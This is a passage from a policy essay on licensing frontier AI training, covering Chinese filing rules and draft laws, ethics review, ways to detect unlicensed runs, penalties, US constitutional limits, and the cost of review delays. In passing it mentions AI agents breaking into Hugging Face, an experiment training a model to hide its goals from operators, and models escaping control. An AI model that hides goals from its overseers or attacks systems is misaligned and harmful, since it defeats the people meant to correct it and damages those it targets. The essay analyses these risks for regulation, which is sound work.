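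In September 2015 Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute applied to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to edit genes in human embryos, to learn how they develop in their first days. The authority announced its approval the following February. She could not implant the embryos, and she could not start until an ethics committee had also approved the work. Five months is a reasonable wait for a three-year project, but an AI developer may train several new versions of a model in that time.

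None of the British AI proposals described above uses the authority as its model. Powell chose medicines and nuclear power instead, and neither Holmes's bill nor ControlAI's mentions it. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, discusses the origins of British fertility law in her 2024 book *AI Needs You*, but more as an example of how to settle a public argument about new technology than as a design for licensing AI.

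This kind of licensing would still suit AI better than a plain ban in one respect. Parliament could prohibit a dangerous kind of training, let an authority license justified exceptions, and set a few limits that no licence could override. Those limits would be harder to choose than the 14-day limit on embryo research, because an inspector can count days but has no equally simple way to measure whether a model is becoming too capable.

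The authority also began with a voluntary scheme. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and Parliament took another 12 years to pass the Act. From 1985, a Voluntary Licensing Authority set up by the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists inspected clinics and approved research, without legal power to stop it. When the statutory authority took over in 1991, British reviewers had already spent several years granting and refusing applications. The AI Security Institute has been testing models since 2023, but it has never had to decide whether a model may go ahead.

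## Proposed licensing authorities in China

Chinese scholars have proposed requiring a permit to develop some kinds of AI, but the government has not published its own bill. No Chinese authority licenses the training of frontier models, though the government already checks chatbots before they open to the public, and companies must submit ethically risky AI research to a review committee.

### What companies must file today

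The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which have applied to services offered to the public in mainland China since 15 August 2023. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilization capabilities". *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) explains that the first phrase covers services that can influence opinion, such as forums, and the second covers those that could organise collective action. In practice, almost any general-purpose chatbot qualifies. Providers of recommendation algorithms have had similar duties since 2022, according to the law firm Han Kun's 2026 overview of Chinese AI rules.

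The provider sends its file to the regulator's provincial office, which passes it to the national one. The file includes the provider's own security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Under technical guidance from 2024, a provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

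China's pass marks are clearer than those in any American bill, but they mostly measure what a chatbot says about politics, discrimination and other sensitive subjects. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that the Chinese rules classify systems mainly by their capacity to shape political discourse.

This process is legally a filing rather than a licence, but it works much like a release licence because companies wait for clearance before a general launch. Baidu kept its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in limited testing from March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, once regulators had cleared it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. The regulator can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

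The Interim Measures take this indirect form because Chinese ministries cannot create a new kind of licence through their own rules. Creating one at the national level takes a law or a decision of the State Council, China's cabinet. As ministry rules, the Measures could require filing but could not openly require permission.

The rules also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory could therefore train a model of any size and let its own staff use it without filing anything under these rules. The research model behind the Hugging Face break-in would have been exempt if a Chinese company had built it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which scores how far several countries' rules reach, gives China the top mark for controlling models' output and zero for agents.

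An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, did not close this gap. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the amendment as requiring ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments. But Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the new article directs the state to strengthen them and sets no detailed duties for companies.

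### Two drafts by scholars

In 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a national AI law, and two groups of scholars wrote their own drafts, which have no legal force. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, published the first version of its model law that August, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). The other draft is *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024).

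| | CASS model law, version 1.0 | Zhang and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Developing or providing anything on a "negative list" | Nothing, unless another law requires a licence |
| Lighter duty | Providers of unlisted services file within 10 working days of launch | Providers of "critical AI" register within 7 working days of an official notice |
| What goes in | A security assessment, technical documents, management systems, staff qualifications, and proof of funds and premises | A registration, then a risk assessment at least once a year |
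| Time limit for officials | 10 working days for a first check, then 45 days, with one extension of 10 | 30 working days to record the registration or ask for more |
| Grounds for refusal | Not listed; presumably failure to meet the permit conditions | None |
| Main penalty | An order to stop and a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue | For serious violations, up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
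| Authority | A new National AI Office | Existing departments, with a coordinating body |

### The negative list

The CASS draft comes closest to proposing a development licence. Anyone developing a listed product or service would need a permit before starting, and the draft's definition of research and development includes training and optimising models. Providing the product to others would also require a permit.

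The National AI Office would write the list and update it periodically, considering how important each kind of AI is to the economy and society and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, stole or misused it. The draft has no compute threshold and does not specify whether frontier models would be on the list. Because the list covers "products and services", a company could argue that it excludes a model built only for the company's own research.

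DigiChina also collected experts' comments on the draft in Webster and Zhou's *Forum*. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold back technological progress, and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, found the draft "hazy" about which abilities counted as high risk. They were right to focus on the list, because the permit would have little to do with frontier training unless the list included frontier models. If it did, China would have one of the strictest systems proposed anywhere.

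Only an organisation established in mainland China and headed by a Chinese citizen could apply. It would need qualified staff, an ethics review system, an emergency plan, "safe and controllable" technical measures and enough money. As in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, most of these conditions concern the company more than the model. The draft does not specify a level of risk at which officials must refuse an application, but it would require them to explain any refusal in writing.

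The application documents seem to assume that a product already exists. They include a security assessment report and summaries of logs from the safety measures, which a company could not supply before pre-training. A workable law would need separate application forms for development and release.

The wait would be fairly short, about ten weeks if the 45 days began after the first check and officials used the extension. Under the CASS draft, a developer would have to keep waiting if officials missed the deadline, whereas the American drug law of 1938 treated a missed deadline as consent.

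A permit would state its duration and scope. The holder would have to apply again if technical improvements, new uses or new kinds of users changed the risks. This requirement would close a gap in the American release bills, though the office would have to define how large a change required a new application. After a major security incident or repeated smaller ones, the office could suspend the permit, then revoke it if the holder did not correct the fault or had another incident.

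The fine for working without a permit has the same gap as the FRONTIER Act's revenue test. A new company with no sales would owe nothing, though officials could still order it to stop. The clause also cites the article on the public's right to ask the office for clarification, evidently in place of the one banning unlicensed development.

The draft doesn't specify who would run the National AI Office, how long they would serve or what budget they would have. It makes the office responsible for both developing and managing AI, the same combination that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. Shi thought a single office could end the confusion of many regulators claiming the same subject, but only if the law gave it explicit powers and limited those of other regulators. She noted that China's privacy law had named a coordinating regulator without achieving this.

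### What later versions changed

The CASS group kept the negative list in later versions of its model law but revised many of the provisions around it. Version 1.1, released in September 2023, added material on safety and the division of responsibility, according to *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), from the law firm Akin Gump. Version 2.0, released on 16 April 2024, distinguished more clearly between permits for listed AI and registration for all other AI, to avoid burdening most of the industry, according to *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), from the same firm.

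Critics of the first version had also pointed out that it treated open-source models like any others. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) lists open source among the main additions in version 2.0. The University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* describes tax incentives for open-source AI, special compliance guidance and reduced liability for developers who manage their risks well. Version 2.0 would also let a developer who is refused a permit request an official reconsideration or go to court.

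*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, appeared in June 2025. It adds protection for whistleblowers, support for small firms and a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI. The whistleblower clause is the most useful of these for enforcing a training permit, because a company's own engineers are the most likely to know that it has started an unlicensed run. Most of the other changes since 2023 make the law easier for companies to accept.

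### Critical AI

The draft by Zhang and colleagues relies on supervision rather than requiring permission. It defines critical AI to include systems used in critical infrastructure, systems that significantly affect people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) that reach "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". The draft leaves that level to later rules.

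Scale of use is an awkward test for a training law because a model has no users until it has been trained. If a model had to meet all three measures, a very large one kept inside the company might not qualify. A provider would register only after officials had told it that its system was critical. Officials could request more documents but could not refuse registration.

Officials could afterwards test critical AI at random, commission audits, inspect premises and, with approval, seize equipment used for illegal development. For serious violations, they could suspend a company's business and temporarily bar the responsible managers from senior posts. A separate article in the draft would require developers of general-purpose AI to work on "value alignment", assess safety regularly and report the results. None of these provisions would require a developer to wait before training.

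A bigger weakness is that the draft exempts AI research and free, open-source AI. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of strong models. Exempting small open projects would make sense, but this exemption has no size limit. A company could also try to describe a large training run as research.

### Ethics review of AI research

China's ethics rules cover research that its chatbot rules exempt. Trial measures that took effect in December 2023 require universities, research institutes and companies to set up a science and technology ethics committee if they do ethically sensitive work in fields such as the life sciences, medicine and AI. A committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. The most sensitive projects need a second review by outside experts.

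The measures list seven kinds of research for this second review. Four concern biology and medicine, such as editing the genes of human embryos. China Electronics News gives the three that concern AI:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks

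In April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments published more detailed measures for AI alone, again on a trial basis. They cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. The text, in the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), expressly includes companies. It works as follows:

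1. The project leader applies to the organisation's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if there is no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, tests, expected uses, funding, ethical risks and emergency plans.
2. At least five members meet to consider it. They have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, with more time for complex cases.
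3. The applicant has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the appeal has good grounds, the committee makes a new decision within seven working days.
4. A project on the second-review list then goes to experts chosen by a ministry or local government, who have 30 days to give their opinion. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of that opinion.
5. The committee checks approved projects at least once a year, or every six months for those on the list, and can suspend or end them.

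Geopolitechs compares this to an official approval process, and it is probably the closest existing rule to a licence for AI experiments. Unlike most American biosafety review, it applies to company research even without government funding.

This arrangement is still far from an independent board, because the company's own committee makes the first decision, hears the appeal and issues the final ruling. A service centre cannot carry out both reviews of the same project, but no similar rule stops an employer from pressing its own committee to approve a valuable model. The committee must base its decision on the experts' opinion, but it is unclear what would happen if it disregarded that opinion.

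The list would miss many experiments that worry AI safety researchers. Suppose a company wanted to train a small model, on a sealed computer, to hide a goal from its operators. The company's committee might review the project, because one of the criteria is whether people can control the system. But the model could not sway public opinion or make decisions in a dangerous setting, so the project would probably not need a second review by outside experts. A new general-purpose chatbot probably would, because it could influence public opinion. Even then, the 2023 measures let a project skip the second review if another official procedure already checks its ethics, and the 2026 measures have a similar clause for AI that goes through filing.

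It is also uncertain whether the penalties would deter developers. The August 2025 draft of the AI measures left penalties to existing laws, according to Geopolitechs. China's law on scientific progress lets officials order corrections, confiscate illegal gains, recover public research money and bar serious offenders from publicly funded projects. Losing public funding might not deter a rich private developer.

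The system is also new. On 9 May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot in provinces with national AI innovation zones to work out how ethics review should operate in practice (Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026). The pilot includes companies that develop AI (Digital Policy Alert's *China*, 2026). These provinces' decisions will partly determine how strict the committees are.

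### The national law and the case for permits

Progress toward a national AI law has slowed. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but the 2025 plan mentioned only legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Many observers concluded that the government had paused the project. Geopolitechs reported that several deputies to the National People's Congress, the legislature, still asked for a comprehensive law that year. According to Legal 500, the legislature's own work plans for 2025 and 2026 include AI legislation, but no official draft is public. China had not enacted a law when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* appeared in October 2026.

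Delay could make the scholars' drafts obsolete. CASS scholars wrote a draft privacy law in 2005 at a government office's request, but the effort then stalled for years. The privacy law China passed in 2021 contained little of their text.

The CASS drafters argue that China's present rules are "patches", each written for one problem, and that AI needs a "tailored suit". They also want a dedicated regulator because AI affects so many fields. One of them, Wang Jun, argues that clear obligations improve the business environment. A list of products that need a licence can help with that, since a company whose product is not on it knows it only has to file.

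Other Chinese scholars prefer to keep adding rules for particular uses. *AI Governance in Higher Education* cites Ding, who argued in 2024 for an approach that adapts to each context. In a 2025 comparison of AI governance models, Ling Bin and Ma Runyi of Peking University contrast the European Union's "paternalistic" prevention with the "partner" regulation they see in China and Britain. A compulsory permit before development would move China towards the European end of their scale. Qiheng Chen, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, thought anyone proposing a new regulator should first identify the harms that existing laws cannot address.

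Training runs that never lead to a public service are a good counterexample to Chen's argument, because the filing rules exempt them and the ethics rules leave the decision largely to the developer. A permit for the few largest runs could also coexist with separate rules for medicine, finance and other uses. The State Council could create the permit by regulation, without waiting for a comprehensive law.

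## Detecting violations, punishing them and surviving in court

A developer that fails to get permission could train the model in secret. Officials would then have to detect the training run, prove who was responsible and defend the law in court against a company with skilled lawyers. The American bills are much more specific about punishment than about detection.

### Finding an unlicensed run

The largest runs are hard to hide. A run of 10^26 operations would take three months on about 32,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, working at 40% of their top speed. With cooling, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as about 35,000 American homes. A run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, would need a tenth of that, and a tenant drawing 4.5 megawatts would not stand out in a commercial data centre. Newer chips reduce the power needed for both runs.

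| Source of information | What officials could learn | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Planned runs, or models about to go on sale | The senators' 2024 framework; the Sanders and Casar bill; S. 5061, for models on sale |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Who has enough computing power for a large run | The 2024 framework; S. 5616; ControlAI's British bill |
| Inspectors | What a company or data centre is doing | *Certified Safe*; the Sanders and Casar bill, for models; ControlAI's British bill |
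| Monitoring devices or software | How much the chips are working, and perhaps on what | S. 2938, which asks for proposals |

Developers' reports mostly cover companies that intend to comply. They also help later enforcement, because it is easier to prove that a report is missing or false than that a training run was dangerous. S. 5061, which the U.S. Senate received on 21 July 2026, would require developers to enter each frontier model in a public registry before selling it. The registry would not include models that stayed inside the company.

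President Biden's 2023 order required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies. Mark and Scher think the law might support collecting information about large runs, but would be a risky basis for restricting models. Nobody challenged the order in court before Trump revoked it.

Suppliers can identify customers who never file anything. S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill, would extend federal oversight to companies that rent out computing power and to advanced chips, which it identifies by export-control number. However, a data centre a third as powerful as the smallest one the bill covers could still finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about three months at 40% of its top speed.

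A cloud company usually knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but not what the chips compute. It can still rule out many customers as violators, since 3,000 H100s could not reach 10^26 operations in three months even at full speed. It could not prove a violation from rental records alone, because a customer with 50,000 chips might be running an existing model for millions of users. A developer could also rent from several suppliers under different company names, so one office would need to combine the suppliers' reports.

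Inspectors could resolve some of these doubts by reading power and computing records, interviewing staff and examining a sample of the chips. If an unlicensed run used 5% of the chips at a site, a random sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors would then have to work out what that chip was being used for.

Inspectors would usually need consent or a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to search a business without its consent, although a judge could approve a routine inspection even with no evidence of a violation. The Court exempts closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four, including mining and gun dealing. An AI law could make consent to inspection a condition of a licence, but it would still need a fast warrant procedure for companies that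 never applied for one.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what chips compute. Chips would regularly record a digital fingerprint of the weights they hold. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. Fingerprints from a hidden run would not match any declared run. The method needs chips that their owners cannot tamper with and a reliable register of where the chips are.

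By 2025, proposals for verifying compliance were well ahead of the technology they needed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent approaches that relied on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. It found that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software for estimating a chip's location. This could help officials find smuggled chips, but a licensing body would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

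Reinforcement learning may make large runs easier to split among sites, because many computers can generate attempts separately and exchange updated weights less often than in pre-training. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers around the world to train a 32-billion-parameter model this way. That model was far below the American thresholds, so it is only weak evidence that a developer could hide a frontier run.

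Until technical monitoring works, officials may depend mainly on whistleblowers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage them, so an engineer who keeps the computers running might not qualify.

### Prison, fines and dissolution

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the harshest penalties of the American bills. According to Tom's Guide, certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting without a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke the law. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that other employees could be banned from the industry for 10 years. The Act also prohibits funding superintelligence, so investors might be liable.

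A company could lose its authorisation and any property connected with the violation. The sponsors' summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains would force the company to dissolve. These penalties would apply to attempts to get round the rules as well as open violations.

Sanders and Casar describe the 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some of those penalties are harsher; since 2004, federal law has required at least 25 years in prison for making an atomic weapon without authority.

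Recklessness normally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. A manager who honestly miscounted operations would probably escape prison, but one who told staff not to count could go to prison. The industry ban could discourage reporting, because an engineer who revealed an illegal run would be admitting to working on it. Antitrust officials deal with a similar problem by sparing the first member of a cartel to confess. An AI law could likewise protect the first employee to report an illegal run.

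The other texts rely on fines. In August 2026, Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. The last column compares the fines with that figure.

| Text | Violation | Fine | Share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Refusing to take part in testing or supply material, or releasing a model without doing so | At least $1 million a day | 0.56% |
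| Great American AI Act draft | Failing to comply | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to 0.56% per violation |
| S. 5061 | Selling a model without giving the NSA early access | At least $100,000 a day | 0.056% |
| FRONTIER Act | Operating without a current disclosure statement | $10,000 a day | 0.0056% |

A company of that size could ignore S. 2938 for a year and cover the minimum penalty of $365 million with about two days' revenue. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose much more. Within weeks, the same minimum would ruin a small company that had only modified a large model. A penalty set as a percentage of revenue would suit both better. The 10% maximum in ControlAI's British bill would come to $6.5 billion for the larger company. A law would still need a fixed minimum for laboratories with no sales.

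The fine also has to be large enough to make up for violations that go undetected. Suppose a company expects to gain $50 million from an early launch and thinks officials have a one-in-four chance of catching it. The launch would still be profitable on average if the fine were less than $200 million. Better detection would let Congress set lower fines.

If officials discover a violation during a training run, they need to stop the run before deciding on a fine. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering developers to use that ability. A judge could hold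 executives in contempt if they defied a court order.

### Whether a licence restricts speech

A company would probably challenge a licensing law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher, who analyze this question in the most detail, conclude that requiring approval before training or release is generally lawful if Congress drafts the law carefully, but that secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend in court. Scher works for MIRI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions for AI models.

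They think training code probably counts as speech because people write it for other people to read. Weights probably don't count, because they are long lists of numbers that instruct a machine. A model's output may count as the speech of the person who used the model to write it.

Their main case on code concerns Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal court ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. A panel of appeals judges agreed in 1999 but limited its decision to source code, the version that programmers read. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so no court today has to follow *Bernstein*.

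Even if code is speech, the government can regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated software as partly expressive but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. A training licence would be easier to defend because it would mainly control the operation of computers. Its conditions could concern theft, containment and hacking ability, regardless of what opinions the model might express. A court would then probably ask only whether the rule substantially served an important public interest.

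Developers can reasonably reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so a court may not be able to separate the machine from the expression. Choosing training data and rewarding some answers over others also resemble editing, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expression. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, emphasises listeners' rights, which extend even to receiving foreign propaganda. But law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

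Safety tests could also affect what models say about politics. Mark and Scher acknowledge that training a model to pass one test can change its behaviour elsewhere. Testing whether a model gives instructions for making bioweapons also involves judging the content of its text. If a court applied its strictest standard for that reason, the government would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn.

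The two authors think such a rule could survive in court, based on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court there upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful ways to resolve disputes, without proof of an imminent attack. The precedent applies more readily to help with weapons than to the risk that a model might one day escape control. The authors admit that some judges may find that risk too abstract.

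If releasing a model is speech, a release licence is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. Courts accept some such licences, but want four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. Most approval schemes are hard to reconcile with the last safeguard because they put the burden of proof on the developer. That burden might still be lawful, since the leading opinion in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) did not require a city to justify in court its refusal of ordinary business licences.

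The open-ended pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would be harder to defend if training counted as speech. Mark and Scher warn that a moratorium comes close to the kind of restraint courts presume unconstitutional. The sponsors' best argument would be that the pause stops companies from building a machine but leaves them free to write about it.

### Forbidding a run and forbidding a paper

A law that classified AI research as secret would restrict publication directly. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that Mark and Scher draw from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A forecast about future AI models would probably not meet that test.

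The proposals' best precedent for secrecy is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The Atomic Energy Act treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it. A federal judge used that law to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. The judge also had clear evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do, and nobody has comparable evidence for superintelligence.

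A licensing board should therefore regulate experiments and avoid restricting papers where it can. For example, it could forbid a company to train a model that hides its goals but let the researchers publish their proposed method. Other laboratories could then copy the method, although the board could still stop American laboratories from using it in a frontier training run.

Publishing a model's weights falls between these cases because it distributes a working system along with information about it. Mark and Scher treat publication as a release that the government may license. They cite court decisions that allowed restrictions on computer files for making guns, in which judges focused more on what the files could do than on what they expressed.

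### What Congress can leave to an agency

Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has applied this test leniently for decades, including in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Agencies can even decide, within such limits, what counts as a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court allowed the Attorney General to ban new drugs temporarily because Congress had specified what he must consider first.

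The yearly adjustment that The Standard describes in the Sanders and Casar bill would probably survive a court challenge if the law specified what the secretary should consider. S. 5616 and S. 2938 avoid the question by leaving the final decision on a new threshold to Congress. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), that decision would have to pass both houses and go to the president, like any other bill.

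Agencies are more likely to lose in court when they claim large powers under vague laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear permission from Congress to push power companies away from coal. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to license frontier AI in general, and that Congress would have to grant that power explicitly.

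They consider slow procedure the biggest legal obstacle to approval regulation. A major rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review before the public sees it, 30 to 180 days in public comment and up to 90 more in final review. These steps can take seven to twelve months in total, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. A threshold that the secretary revised every year could be nearly out of date by the time it took effect.

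Congress could exempt the threshold from some of these steps. Agencies can also skip public comment for "good cause". Officials gave that reason when they issued security rules on pilots' licences in 2003, well after the September 11 attacks, and a court accepted it. The agency would still have to explain why it chose its number, since judges can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

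If a law carries criminal penalties, people must also be able to tell what it forbids. A limit of 10^25 operations is clear enough, but a researcher facing 20 years in prison could argue that "exceeds human performance in most domains" is too vague.

### Seizing a model

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, but the government usually owes nothing for property that it confiscates because of a crime. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court let a state keep a couple's car after the husband used it for sex with a prostitute, without paying the innocent wife for her share. A developer could therefore expect no payment for the weights from an illegal training run. A cloud company that had rented chips to the developer could lose them too, unless Congress protected owners who did not know about the illegal run.

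The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines limits how severe the penalties can be. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller had failed to declare $357,144 in cash, and the Supreme Court held that confiscating all of it was grossly disproportionate. A company could make the same argument if the government confiscated a data centre worth billions because a training run had gone slightly over the threshold.

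It is harder to say whether the government would have to compensate companies for models they built lawfully before the ban. The Sanders and Casar bill's rules on dangerous abilities could affect some of these models. A ban on selling them would probably not require compensation, since the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling lawfully acquired eagle feathers in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979). Physical seizure usually does require it, as the Court confirmed in a 2015 case about raisins. Testing could also lead to claims for compensation if the government promises to protect a company's trade secrets and then discloses them.

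An order to delete weights resembles both a ban and a seizure. The government could cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which Virginia cut down healthy-looking cedar trees that carried a disease dangerous to nearby apple orchards. The state owed the owners nothing for the trees' value. A company would reply that its model had harmed nobody. Congress could avoid much of this litigation by offering a fixed payment for models built before the law. The payment would also encourage companies to declare those models.

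## Delay, protection of incumbents and foreign competition

Even a lawful, well-staffed licensing body might do more harm than good. Opponents argue that it would hold up useful models, protect the largest companies from competition and help China overtake the United States. The severity of these problems would depend largely on how long a review takes and how many developers need one.

### How long approval takes

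The closest American precedents are slow. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that the Food and Drug Administration took a median of 2.8 years to review new drug applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, though the agency may have saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence. These figures cover only the agency's review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the whole regulatory pipeline.

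The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviews can take years. Southern Company applied in March 2008 to build and run two reactors at its Vogtle site in Georgia, and received the licences in February 2012. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016, and the commission issued the final rule certifying it in January 2023. The company says it spent more than $500 million preparing the application. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

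AI companies work to a much shorter schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the political news site Freedom Bunker. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Amodei calls even that "very substantial".

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
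| Review of NuScale's reactor design | About 6 years |
| Licences for the Vogtle reactors | Nearly 4 years |
| Standard drug review, 2018 median | 10.1 months |
| From GPT-5.6's reported clearance to the release of GPT-6 Astra | 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's delay to its next pre-training run | At least 6 weeks |
| Four Gemini 4 releases | About 5 weeks |

If a model waited ten months for a release licence, its developer could have five newer ones ready at the rate OpenAI released models over the summer. But this count exaggerates the problem, because several releases can come from one base model. A three-month review before pre-training could run while the company was still preparing its data and computers.

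Frequent updates are harder to fit into a review process. Guha and colleagues describe a partial solution that the FDA has begun to use for medical devices containing AI. The manufacturer submits a plan for future changes with its first application and can then make those changes without a new review. An AI board could do the same for routine fine-tuning, but it could not approve in advance a change that gave a model unexpected abilities.

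Opponents can also point to the time needed to set up a licensing system. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the same article, estimates that creating an agency and its standards would take months, if not years. This delay matters most under the Sanders and Casar pause and much less if companies can continue under temporary rules.

### What delay costs and what review prevents

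Research on drug regulation has found that both strict and hurried reviews can do harm. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after Congress tightened the law in 1962. Introductions fell in other countries too, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that faster reviews after 1992 had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before an official deadline were more likely than others to cause serious safety problems later.

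The best-known success of drug review depended on delay. In September 1960, an American company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. While she waited for better evidence, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but the FDA confirmed only 17 American cases.

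The harm from slow nuclear licensing is harder to measure. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971, so delaying a reactor can cause deaths if a coal plant runs in its place. But licensing is only one cause of delay. The Vogtle reactors entered service 11 and 12 years after receiving their licences.

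Nobody can do a similar calculation for frontier AI yet, because no regulator has reviewed a series of training runs. It would have to compare the benefits lost to delay with the harm that delay prevents. Amodei fears that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose such an attack would do $300 billion of damage and a three-month delay would cost the public $10 billion in lost benefits. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the attack by more than about 3.3 percentage points. These figures are guesses, so the example doesn't show whether review is worthwhile.

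Extra time also has to be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to reveal much about how later ones might go wrong. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. That is a good argument for delay only if companies spend the time on safety, and a licensing body could make them show that they had.

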